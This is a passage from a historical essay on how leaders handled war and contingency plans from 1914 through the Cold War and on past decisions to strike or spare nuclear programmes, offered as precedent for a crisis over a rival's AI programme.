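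The Allies carried out their largest plan, the Dyle plan, almost exactly as written. Belgium had ended its formal staff contacts with France in 1936 and remained neutral, so Allied armies could not enter the country until Germany invaded it. The plan, adopted in November 1939, was that they would then advance to the river Dyle and fight there, to keep the battle away from French industry. In March 1940 Gamelin added the Breda variant, in which the French Seventh Army, until then his best reserve, would race along the coast to join the Dutch. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, had warned in December 1939 that if the main German attack came further south, in the centre, France might lack the forces to answer it.

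The original German plan would have met this advance more or less head-on. But in January a German aircraft carrying parts of the plan came down in Belgium. Hitler and his generals moved their main effort over the next weeks to the Ardennes, the wooded hills south of the Allied line of advance, while the French kept their own plan and made it riskier.

On 9 May the French government was collapsing because Paul Reynaud, who had replaced Daladier in March, wanted to dismiss Gamelin. The German attack the next morning saved the general's job. Georges telephoned to ask whether to carry out the Dyle operation, and Gamelin replied that he saw no alternative, since the Belgians were calling for help. The armies moved as planned. On 13 May German troops crossed the Meuse behind them at Sedan, and a week later German tanks reached the Channel. According to the New York Review of Books, the French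 dead numbered 124,000 in six weeks.

Gamelin's reply to Georges was close to what Moltke had told the Kaiser, though Gamelin had had the winter to prepare an alternative. This time nobody overruled a minister, because there was hardly a functioning government to object.

### The American colour plans

The United States planned seriously for war with Britain. The 1930 version of its plan, War Plan Red, provided for seizing Halifax to cut Canada off from British reinforcements. A Canadian officer had already written a plan in 1921 for raids into the northern United States if an American invasion seemed near. Erslev explains that American planners kept working on Red in the 1930s because the Royal Navy was still the only foreign force that could seriously threaten the American mainland. Before 1938 the only hostile coalition they planned for was Britain and Japan together, in Red-Orange, but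 neither that war nor a war with Britain alone took place.

Officers worked on War Plan Orange, the plan for war against Japan, from about 1906 until its last version in 1938. For most of that time the Navy intended an early offensive across the Pacific. In the 1930s the Army argued for three years against trying to hold the Philippines. It preferred to defend a triangle formed by Alaska, Hawaii and Panama and to put economic pressure on Japan. The 1938 version was a compromise. The Navy agreed to the triangle and removed the language about an early offensive west of Hawaii, and the plan implied that help would reach the Philippines but gave no date.

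By then a war with Japan alone looked less likely. In 1939 the planners began the five Rainbow plans, each for a different combination of enemies, allies and theatres:

- Rainbow 1 was for defending the Western Hemisphere as far as ten degrees south, and Roosevelt approved it orally in October 1939.
- Rainbow 2 was for a war against Japan alongside allies in the western Pacific. The planners dropped it after the German victories of 1940.
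- Rainbow 3 extended the American effort into the western Pacific without those allies.
- Rainbow 4 was for defending the whole hemisphere in case the Axis got hold of the British and French fleets. Roosevelt approved it in August 1940.
- Rainbow 5 was for fighting alongside Britain, with the main effort against Germany and a defensive strategy in the Pacific.

Rainbow 5 grew out of a memorandum by Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, who still believed in Orange but thought Britain's survival mattered more. The planners developed it through staff talks with the British in early 1941. Roosevelt followed the work but, according to Erslev, never formally approved the plan before the United States entered the war. The services still put it into effect after Pearl Harbor, while the conditions for Rainbow 4, which he had approved, never arose.

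Commanders were still changing their preparations in the last months of peace. In the summer of 1941 the Army reversed its view of the Philippines and began sending B-17 bombers there, hoping to deter Japan. In November, as talks with Japan were failing, Stark and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked the secretary of state for about three more months. The secretary and Roosevelt instead sent Japan what amounted to an ultimatum. The Japanese destroyed most of the bombers in their first attacks.

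The war that followed resembled both plans in outline. The United States put Germany first, as in Rainbow 5, and fought its way across the Pacific much as Orange had proposed. But Japan had put the battleships at Pearl Harbor out of action, so aircraft carriers led the advance. The garrison in the Philippines surrendered in the spring of 1942 without relief. The Americans went on the offensive in the Solomon Islands that August, much sooner than one would expect under a defensive strategy in the Pacific.

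### The cases by outcome

| Plan | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| German deployment in the west, 1914 | The Kaiser tried to redirect it, then gave way | Carried out as written |
| Russian general mobilisation, 1914 | The Tsar cancelled it for a day, then ordered it | Carried out as written |
| French covering force, 1936 | Ministers appealed to the League instead of using it against Germany | Declined |
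| French aid to Czechoslovakia, 1938 | France helped to arrange the Munich agreement | Overtaken, arguably declined |
| Case Green, 1938 | Germany obtained the border areas without a war | Overtaken |
| French offensive to help Poland, 1939 | The army made a short advance and stopped | Carried out in altered form, on a token scale |
| Operation Pike, 1940 | Germany attacked in the west before any order | Overtaken |
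| Plan R 4, 1940 | The Admiralty took the troops off the ships, and Germany seized the ports | Overtaken, arguably declined |
| Dyle plan with the Breda variant, 1940 | The Allies advanced into Belgium and Germany cut them off | Carried out as written |
| War Plan Red | The United States and Britain did not fight | Never triggered |
| War Plan Orange | Its main ideas guided the Pacific war | Carried out in altered form |
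| Rainbow 4 | The Axis did not gain the Allied fleets | Never triggered |
| Rainbow 5 | The services put it into effect after Pearl Harbor | Carried out in altered form |

On this classification, leaders carried out six plans and declined one, or three if the arguable cases count as refusals. That rate of execution is far higher than the two in nine for peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes, but these are famous cases, not a representative sample, and Orange and Rainbow 5 belong to the same war. The difference in circumstances probably matters more than the numbers. In five of the six cases, fighting had begun before the leaders decided, because another power had attacked their country or a state they meant to defend. The exception was the German deployment of 1914. The French ministers of 1936 had to decide whether to start the fighting over a treaty violation that had not yet hurt anyone.

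## What became of Cold War plans when a crisis came?

The largest plans of the Cold War were for a general war in Europe that never came. Halfmoon and the other American plans of 1946 to 1949 were never triggered. Neither were their successors, which later presidents had divided into smaller nuclear options, or the Soviet plans. One Soviet plan from 1964, written for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, survived in the Czech military archives. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* reports that the planners assumed NATO would strike first, that Warsaw Pact armies would repel the attack and reach the Lyon area of France within nine days, and that both sides would use nuclear weapons routinely. The head of Soviet military intelligence, General Ivashutin, argued in a study the same year that the offensive was feasible however badly nuclear weapons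 devastated Europe. The documents contain no evidence that Moscow meant to start such a war, and no Soviet leader ever had to decide whether to trust Ivashutin's estimate.

The crises that American presidents did face were smaller. In most of them, the president had to decide whether to use force first or whether to widen a war that others were fighting. That position was closer to France's in 1936 than to America's after Pearl Harbor.

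### Indochina, 1954

In October 1953 President Eisenhower adopted the New Look, a policy of answering any aggression by Soviet-bloc armed forces with military force. The policy relied on air power instead of a large army and, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, treated nuclear weapons like other munitions. A January 1954 policy paper on Southeast Asia listed what the United States would do if China sent its army into Indochina, where France had been fighting the communist-led Viet Minh since 1946. The paper included no agreed military response if the French began to lose without a Chinese invasion.

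The French began to lose in March, when the Viet Minh attacked Dien Bien Phu, a French garrison in a remote valley in north-western Vietnam, and soon closed its airstrip with artillery. General Paul Ely, the French chief of staff, went to Washington for help and discussed an American air strike with Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. French and American officers then worked out a plan that the French called Vulture. About sixty B-29 bombers from the Philippines, escorted by carrier aircraft, would bomb the besiegers by night. Some Pentagon officers also studied using atomic bombs.

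Radford wanted to go ahead. The Air Force chief gave qualified support, but the heads of the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps were opposed. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief, who had commanded in Korea, argued that bombing would not decide the battle and that ground troops would have to follow. On 3 April Radford and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles presented the case to the leaders of Congress, who would not back it until allies, above all Britain, had promised to take part.

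Eisenhower would intervene only if allies took part, Congress approved, and France kept its own troops in the war and sped up independence for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. In late April the British cabinet refused to take part, and the garrison surrendered on 7 May.

Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower would have ordered the strike if Britain had agreed. Some read the conditions as a way to refuse an ally without saying no, and others think he was seriously preparing to fight in a coalition. The conditions made sense for a long war in Indochina, but he had little chance of meeting them in the few weeks the garrison had left.

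*Council of War* (Rearden 2012), an official history of the Joint Chiefs, covers this episode under the heading "Testing the New Look". It was an odd test of that policy because the aggressor was not the kind of Soviet-bloc army the policy described. The measures planned against China were never triggered. Eisenhower did refuse to order Vulture, but that option was drafted during the crisis, so his refusal is not a case of a leader declining a contingency plan.

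### Berlin, 1961

Few crises were planned for as extensively as the one over Berlin. West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, and American, British and French forces reached it by agreed roads, railways and air corridors. At the end of 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened their rights in the city. NATO's *Military Planning for Berlin Emergency (1961-1968)* (2011) recounts that in April 1959 the three allies set up a joint staff, Live Oak, to plan responses to a blockade that would not depend on an airlift like the one in 1948. The staff still kept an airlift as an option. The University of Toronto's *11 October 1961* lists Live Oak's tasks as small military probes to find out whether the other side would block access by force, airlifts where needed, and limited ground and air forces to show that the allies would fight.

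All this planning was for a loss of allied access to West Berlin. On 13 August 1961 East German troops and police instead closed the border between East and West Berlin, first with barbed wire and then with a wall. They did this to stop their own citizens from leaving, and allied traffic continued. Burr (2010), in *Why is "Poodle Blanket" Classified?*, calls the Wall a contingency "for which no plan had been prepared".

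Kennedy's advisers showed little interest in tearing the barrier down, since it stood on the Soviet side of the line and seemed likely to end the flow of refugees that had alarmed Khrushchev. The mayor of West Berlin, Willy Brandt, wrote to Kennedy demanding more than protests. Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson to the city, and about 1,500 soldiers drove in on the autobahn. The convoy looked much like one of Live Oak's probes, but nobody had blocked the road, and the convoy was meant to reassure the West Berliners.

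The most elaborate plans came afterwards. That autumn a group in the Pentagon set out possible Soviet and East German moves, Western responses and Soviet counter-moves. The document was so bulky that someone named it the Horse Blanket. The group cut it to the most likely moves, in a version called the Pony Blanket, and in early October to a few pages, called the Poodle Blanket. This last version gave a preferred order of actions if the Soviets denied access: small probes, then economic embargoes and naval harassment, then a large non-nuclear operation, and finally nuclear weapons, starting with selective attacks. Kennedy sent it to General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, on 20 October.

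Neither Kennedy's government nor its allies treated any of this as a commitment. The day after Kennedy's letter, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that their proposal for a government-wide plan had merit but that practical considerations made its usefulness doubtful at that stage (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *United States Outline Plan on Berlin*, 1961). NATO's instructions to its commanders that month, since released, left the execution of approved plans to "decisions by governments at the time" (NATO, 2011). Norstad's staff described their Berlin plans as a catalogue from which leaders could select (NATO, *SHAPE Berlin Contingency Plans*, 1962).

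Kennedy found the catalogue hard to use. After officials briefed him on it in July 1962, a White House military aide wrote that he "never clearly understood" where those plans fitted into the whole. In August a diplomat, John Ausland, gave him a second briefing organised around the Poodle Blanket, which Kennedy knew better. This briefing raised a dispute that the planners had not settled. Some European governments wanted to plan on using tactical nuclear weapons early, and Norstad tended to agree. Kennedy at first dismissed the issue as theoretical, but McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk persuaded him otherwise. They argued that the allies would see no reason to pay for larger conventional forces if everyone expected to use nuclear weapons at once. Burr recounts that a committee of ambassadors in Washington then obscured the disagreement by describing the nuclear phase in very general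 terms.

The Live Oak plans and the Poodle Blanket were never triggered. In August 1961 Kennedy had no plan to accept or decline, because none covered what had happened. The case is therefore better evidence about the planners than about Kennedy. They had watched the crisis build for almost three years and had prepared for a different Soviet move, although the flow of refugees through Berlin was well known.

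### Cuba, 1962

The planners of 1962 foresaw the event that set off the crisis. On 2 October McNamara gave the Joint Chiefs a list of circumstances in which the United States might have to act against Cuba, and one was the discovery of Soviet offensive weapons on the island. The Atlantic command had two main plans, Operation Plan 312 for air strikes and Operation Plan 316 for an invasion, and had also begun preparing for a blockade. Two weeks after McNamara's memorandum, analysts found medium-range missiles in U-2 photographs.

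Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured some kind of air strike, and the Joint Chiefs did so throughout the crisis. But the air commanders could not promise to destroy every missile, and a strike might lead to an invasion and a Soviet counter-move in Berlin. Kennedy chose a naval blockade of weapons shipments, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on 22 October. The military kept preparing for the strike and the invasion. In the terms used here, Kennedy declined Plans 312 and 316, at least for the time being, after their trigger had occurred. He carried out the blockade, though the preparations made for it in early October may have been too slight to count as a stored plan.

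The next morning Kennedy approved the U-2 reprisal plan described at the start of this account. The plan was looser than a standing order. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962), officials would inform the president if a U-2 was lost. If hostile action was clearly the cause, they expected to recommend "immediate retaliation" against the most likely anti-aircraft missile site. Kennedy also delegated the decision to McNamara in advance, but only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear.

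The recording of the meeting, in the transcript edited by Zelikow, May and colleagues, shows how quickly the participants expected a reprisal to follow the loss of a U-2. The Air Force would know within about fifteen minutes that a plane was down. Eight aircraft on alert could destroy the site within two hours of the loss, so that Washington could announce both events almost together. One adviser warned that they would probably not be able to identify the site that had fired, but nobody seems to have thought this mattered. Another suggested adding oil to the blockade as a possible response to a lost U-2. Kennedy was already worried that Cuban aircraft might answer a reprisal by strafing the crowded airfields in Florida, and he asked for photographs of the airfields.

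Events moved more slowly than that on Saturday 27 October. At 2.03 p.m. an officer told the Joint Chiefs that a U-2 over Cuba was 30 to 40 minutes overdue. During a meeting that began at four, the White House received confirmation that the plane was down and its pilot dead. By then other reconnaissance aircraft had also come under fire. General Maxwell Taylor, who had become chairman of the Joint Chiefs that month, had just passed on their advice to launch the full air strike on Monday and to invade a week later. When he heard about the U-2, he said that aircraft should attack the responsible site the next day. McNamara had already recommended attacking anyone who fired on the next day's flights.

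Kennedy postponed the decision. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), the flights would continue without fighter escort, and he would decide how to return fire once he knew whether the shooting had continued and how the Soviets had replied to his latest offer. In another summary, the JFK Library says that he resisted pressure to act immediately against the missile sites.

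Much of that pressure did not come from the Joint Chiefs. When Taylor got back to the Pentagon at about 6.30, he asked them whether to take out a site. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, usually the most aggressive of them, said no, because they had "little to gain and a lot to lose". General Earle Wheeler of the Army agreed, fearing that Khrushchev might fire one of the missiles. Taylor objected that they had all recommended retaliation on the 23rd, and that if it was wise then, it should be wise now. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, handwritten in 1976, records this exchange and includes a comment that Taylor had misremembered the Chiefs' earlier position. The notes are second-hand, but their account is plausible, because the Chiefs wanted to attack everything on Monday, and a strike on a single site before then would have invited retaliation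 without removing any of the missiles that could reach the United States.

On Sunday Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, after Kennedy had publicly offered not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Although Kennedy had only postponed the reprisal, it seems more accurate to say that he declined it than that the settlement overtook it. The point of the plan was speed, and by waiting until the next day he had already given up the quick, limited exchange he had approved on Tuesday. The situation had also changed since Tuesday, when the advisers had pictured an isolated incident. By Saturday any attack might have been the first shot of an invasion.

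### Nixon and North Korea, April 1969

Less than three months after Richard Nixon took office, a North Korean fighter shot down a US Navy EC-121 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan. The attack, on 15 April 1969 Korean time, killed 31 Americans, according to *EC 121*, a National Security Agency history. North Korea had seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, only fifteen months earlier, so another such attack was not hard to imagine. Yet the Pentagon had no plan for retaliating that spelled out the forces, timings and likely effects, according to *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?* (Wampler, 2010).

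Freedom Drop, a plan for tactical nuclear strikes on North Korea, may have been the one exception. The National Interest's *In 1969, North Korea Shot Down a U.S. Airplane* dates it to after the *Pueblo* seizure, but Wampler counts it among the plans that followed the shootdown. If the earlier date is right, the most complete option available that week was nuclear.

The Joint Chiefs' first rough proposal was for air strikes on one or two airfields. The carriers would need 48 to 72 hours to reach position. By the next day the list also included shelling the coast, a raid across the border, submarine attacks, mining and a blockade. An official paper warned that stronger action would increase the risk of a North Korean counter-attack. On 17 April the Chiefs argued for sending 12 to 24 B-52 bombers from Guam. Warren Nutter, an assistant secretary of defense, complained afterwards that in the first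 twelve hours officials had made "virtually no progress" in analysing the military choices. On 18 April a special group spent nearly eight hours planning the one option still under consideration, probably the seizure of a North Korean merchant ship, but by the next day Nixon had dropped it. He resumed the reconnaissance flights with armed escorts and sent two carriers into the Sea of Japan.

Nixon therefore declined options that his staff had drafted during the crisis, not a stored plan. He then ordered the plans he had lacked, and by September the Pentagon had finished fourteen and was considering eight more. The largest version of one nuclear plan, Freedom Drop, would have used weapons of up to 70 kilotons against all 16 major airfields and dozens of other targets. The Chiefs also drafted a much smaller raid by three B-52s. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird thought the raid more sensible than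 anything he had seen so far, although his military assistant had noted two weeks earlier that they might not want to take any of the options "too seriously".

Confidence in limited strikes fell as the staffs worked on them. The Chiefs thought North Korea might tolerate a quick night attack on one airfield. They refused to plan attacks on two or three, because an attack on more than one target would have to hit at least four to reduce North Korea's ability to retaliate. For a worse provocation they recommended Fresh Storm, a plan to destroy the whole North Korean air force, which they admitted might start a major war. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told colleagues in July that if there were a similar incident, Nixon would probably either do nothing or choose one of the most extreme options.

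The next comparable case came in 1976, under Gerald Ford, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a tree in the border zone. Ford's administration, in which Kissinger was secretary of state, chose a response between doing nothing and launching a major strike. It sent engineers to cut the tree down, with bombers overhead and a carrier offshore.

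### Duck Hook, autumn 1969

Nixon also wanted a quick end to the Vietnam War. In the spring he ordered the Navy to rehearse mine-laying where North Vietnam would notice, although Laird had "serious reservations". When North Vietnam made no concessions, naval officers drew up a plan to mine the port of Haiphong. The 50-page plan, codenamed Duck Hook and dated 20 July, had three versions, which needed one, two or three aircraft carriers. Kissinger and his aides decided that mining alone would not be enough and added the bombing of cities and industry (Burr and Kimball, 2015, *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"*).

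Nixon himself set the condition for escalation when he and his envoys warned Hanoi and Moscow over the summer that he would take drastic measures unless North Vietnam compromised by 1 November. Kissinger assembled a small group of staff and told them to plan a "savage, decisive blow". Their plan, produced by 2 October, called for short, intense attacks meant to do damage that Hanoi could not accept, but not to destroy the country or bring in China or the Soviet Union.

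*Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal* (Burr and Kimball, 2006) reproduces a memorandum by two of Kissinger's aides, Anthony Lake and Roger Morris. They wrote that Nixon had to decide about tactical nuclear weapons before the bombing began, and had to be ready to see the operation through. Planners rarely tell a president so directly that approving a first step may commit him to later ones. Nixon may not have read the papers of 2 October, though Kissinger probably briefed him on them.

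Nixon called the operation off between 2 and 6 October. Laird and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it. Nixon doubted that the public would support him for the three to six months it might take, and large antiwar protests were due in October and November, before and after the planned start. His threats had not changed Hanoi's position. A lull in the fighting also gave him some hope that South Vietnam's army could take over more of the war instead.

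The deadline passed without concessions, so Duck Hook counts as declined, even though Nixon had made up his mind weeks earlier. He also chose not to carry out a threat he had made privately to two governments. He worried that they would see this as weakness, and from 13 to 30 October the armed forces carried out a secret worldwide alert, including flights by nuclear-armed B-52s over Alaska. The alert won no concessions. Burr and Kimball interpret it as a substitute for the cancelled attack, meant to jolt Moscow into putting pressure on Hanoi. That is plausible but not settled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that the State Department's historians, who had full access to the classified record, could not give a definitive account.

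### Did the unused plans make a difference?

By the definitions used here, presidents in these crises refused three plans (the Cuban strike and invasion plans taken together, the U-2 reprisal and Duck Hook) and carried out at most one, the blockade. But a plan can influence events even if no leader orders it. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a historian's view that war plans set the general course of operations, if not the precise one. That may be true once a war begins. When a president decides against an attack, the plan can only have mattered in some other way, such as by showing him the attack's likely consequences or making a smaller step possible.

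The case for the first effect is strongest in Cuba. The transcript by Zelikow and colleagues shows that on 23 October officials discussed needing 134 ships for the invasion, of which about 20 were already military vessels. To find the rest, the government might have to requisition 60 to 70 percent of all the ships in East Coast ports, and one participant warned that this would give the East Coast lumber business to Canada. By the 27th McNamara was talking of 500 sorties on the first day and of calling up reserves at once. He also thought the Soviets might respond by attacking the American missiles in Turkey, and he asked the Joint Staff for two new plans for that case. Kennedy was weighing these consequences against a trade that would remove the missiles from Turkey, which Taylor told the Chiefs nobody else seemed to favour. Kennedy still had to choose, but because of the existing plans he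 had something definite to compare the trade with.

Duck Hook offers weaker support. The planners' estimate that the operation might last for months added to Nixon's doubts about public opinion, but he didn't need a plan to learn that his two senior cabinet secretaries opposed the operation or that protesters were about to march. In Korea, the detailed work on costs came after he had decided, so it can't explain the decision, although it may have made later presidents more cautious. Kennedy had trouble following the Berlin briefing, and leaders can't learn from plans they don't understand.

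Leaders had smaller steps available in every crisis. Naval preparations helped make the blockade of Cuba possible at short notice. Because the strike and invasion forces continued to assemble, Kennedy could postpone an attack without giving it up, and Khrushchev had to take the possibility of one into account. The unused plans probably did affect the outcome in Cuba, though it is hard to separate their influence from that of the blockade and the offer to remove missiles from Turkey. Eisenhower's search for allies in 1954 came too late for Dien Bien Phu but led to a regional defence treaty that September. The United States sent troops to Berlin, and carriers and escorted flights to the area off Korea, but the armed forces could have done this without contingency plans for those crises.

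Leaders may also return to a plan they once declined. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched a large offensive, and in May Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong and a heavy bombing campaign called Linebacker. Burr and Kimball write that the 1969 Duck Hook plans, developed under the naval officer Captain Rembrandt Robinson, foreshadowed the campaign. The main actions were the same, so the earlier planning was not wasted. But in 1972 Nixon was responding to an attack already under way, and most American ground troops, whose losses had turned the public against the war, had gone home.

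## When have leaders ordered or refused attacks on a nuclear programme?

A preventive strike on a nuclear programme is the closest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI programme. Both aim to stop a capability before it exists, so the leader has to rely on estimates of how far the rival has got and what it would do with the capability. The drawbacks of attacking are immediate, while the benefit is avoiding a danger that the leader can't later prove would have appeared. The rival usually hasn't launched an attack, like Pearl Harbor, that would settle whether to strike, so an early strike looks unprovoked. If the leader waits, the rival may already have the weapon by the time of the strike.

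### The Soviet Union, 1945–50

While only the United States had atomic bombs, some American officers argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could use bombs of its own. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes how close this idea came to being officially proposed. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended a new definition of aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to the White House with the paragraphs on this recommendation bracketed for Truman's attention, and said the decision was political. James Forrestal, the defense secretary, added that the change would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

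Truman did not adopt the idea. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into these years, when planners thought mainly about how to win a war. There is better evidence from 1950, when the Air Force chief relieved General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, of his post after he recommended a preventive war in an interview, although the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb by then.

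Truman had no stored plan for a preventive war to decline. The war plans of those years, such as Pincher and Halfmoon, were for a war that had already begun, although their opening atomic air offensive would have been much the same in a preventive war. The military's analysis was also discouraging. A 1949 report estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry and might strengthen its people's will to fight.

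### China, 1963–64

Officials under Kennedy wrote a plan. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear-armed China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified files to trace what followed.

In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to put pressure on China, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, air attacks, and a tactical nuclear weapon. In his covering memorandum, General Curtis LeMay called it "unrealistic to use overt military force", because China might break any promise it made under pressure, and a unilateral American attack could bring retaliation and a wider war. He thought force would work better if Moscow approved.

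In July Kennedy therefore told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev avoided the question and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". At the end of the month the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a contingency plan for a conventional attack. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked him whether aircraft could really carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

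The Chiefs finished the air plan in mid-December, about three weeks after Kennedy's assassination. It required many sorties, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was studying how much a Chinese bomb would matter, which nobody had examined closely. In 1963 he argued that it would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike American territory. In April 1964 he compared four kinds of attack: an American air attack, a Nationalist air attack, sabotage by agents already in China, and a raid by Nationalist teams dropped from the air. Only the American air attack and the airdropped raid seemed possible. A 100-man team could badly damage a plant but not completely destroy it. Even a successful attack would delay the programme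 by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. The United States might not have found all the targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in western China, and analysts concluded that it was a nuclear test site. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September and decided that they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open attacking the sites if war broke out for other reasons, or acting jointly with Moscow. Johnson agreed the same day. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first device on 16 October.

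By the definitions used here, Johnson declined the plan. He may have been lucky to do so, because the analysts were badly wrong about the programme. They assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium and thought there was a plutonium reactor at Baotou. No such reactor existed, so commandos sent only to Baotou would have had no reactor to attack. The bomb used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January 1964. Robert Johnson, relying on the same intelligence, had called that plant "incomplete and possibly incompleteable".

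Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power. This supports the decision not to attack, but Johnson could not have known in 1964 that China would be cautious, and Bundy still expected serious political consequences.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later, Soviet leaders were considering the kind of attack Khrushchev had refused to discuss. Soviet and Chinese troops had been fighting on the border since March 1969. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. In September, the Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport, and border talks began the next month.

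Fuhrmann believes that the Soviet Union seriously contemplated a strike, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether the threat was genuine. If its purpose was to get China to negotiate, it worked, and Soviet leaders may never have decided against attacking. A strike would also have been only partly preventive, because China already had nuclear weapons. However, the case may be a useful guide to a crisis over AI between two nuclear powers, in which each would have to consider that the other might use its nuclear weapons.

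### Kahuta and Yongbyon

India had an easier target in Pakistan, whose uranium-enrichment programme depended on one plant at Kahuta. According to Fuhrmann, India considered striking it under Indira Gandhi and then under her son Rajiv, each time as a joint operation with Israel. India's own installations were also vulnerable, and Pakistan considered attacking them in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks a raid on Kahuta might well have led to war. At the end of 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

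The main North Korean target was also a single complex, at Yongbyon. In the early 1990s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found irregularities there and asked for special inspections. North Korea then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Clinton's defense secretary, William Perry, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". But Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and the Pentagon expected enormous casualties in a new Korean war.

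In June 1994 Clinton was meeting his advisers about sending reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea was willing to freeze its nuclear programme. It is hard to say whether Clinton decided against a strike or Carter's call made the decision unnecessary. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October, but the deal later broke down, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

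### Osiraq and al-Kibar

Menachem Begin gave the first clear order for a peacetime strike on a nuclear programme. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and was subject to IAEA inspection. Israel had approached Iran about a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear sites as early as 1977. Begin overrode the objections of his intelligence chiefs. He said that an Iraqi bomb would have meant another Holocaust, and that he had to act before the reactor started up because bombing it later would have spread radiation over Baghdad.

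The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned it, and the United States briefly held back some fighter aircraft Israel had ordered. Iraq was fighting Iran and did not retaliate. After losing the reactor, Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment, and inspectors learned the extent of that work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The raid may therefore have delayed one route to a bomb while encouraging Saddam Hussein to pursue another.

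In 2007 Ehud Olmert and George W. Bush both considered attacking a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had discovered the reactor, and Olmert, its prime minister, asked Bush to bomb it. "The Air Force could destroy the target, no sweat," Bush wrote in his memoirs, which Fuhrmann quotes. But the CIA, though confident that the building was a reactor, had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme to go with it. After the war in Iraq, Bush was unwilling to bomb another country on that basis. He proposed instead to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it.

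Olmert did not want to wait, and in September Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating. The "severe blowback" that had worried Bush never came. Israel said nothing publicly, Syria bulldozed the site, and few governments protested. Bush may still have been right about an American raid, which would have been harder to keep quiet and would have needed a public justification. His refusal was also less risky than it seemed, since he had good reason to expect that Israel would act without him.

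### Iran

Leaders considered attacking Iran for far longer than they did any other country in these cases. Maloney writes in *What Comes After the 12-Day War* that Israeli and American leaders had warned about Iran's nuclear programme for more than three decades, and that five American presidents had promised to keep Iran from gaining a nuclear weapons capability.

Israel nearly attacked Iran several times. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, the former defence minister Ehud Barak said that he and Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to strike in 2010, but the chief of staff would not confirm that the army was ready. In 2011 two ministers changed their minds, and in 2012 the timing clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. Barak was defending his own record, but if his account is right, the government refused to attack even though its leader wanted to.

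The United States also prepared. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said after the 2025 strikes that two officers at a Pentagon agency had studied Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, for about 15 years. When they began, the United States had no bomb that could reach it, so they helped develop one. Probably few contingency plans have received so much work before being used.

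In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its enrichment in an agreement with the United States and other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. By June 2025 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to make an estimated nine weapons if enriched further. Analysts disagreed about what it intended to do with this stock. Trump's director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* reports that the CIA director, the American commander in the region and Israeli intelligence agreed that Iran had the components to build one quickly, which could be true even if Gabbard was right.

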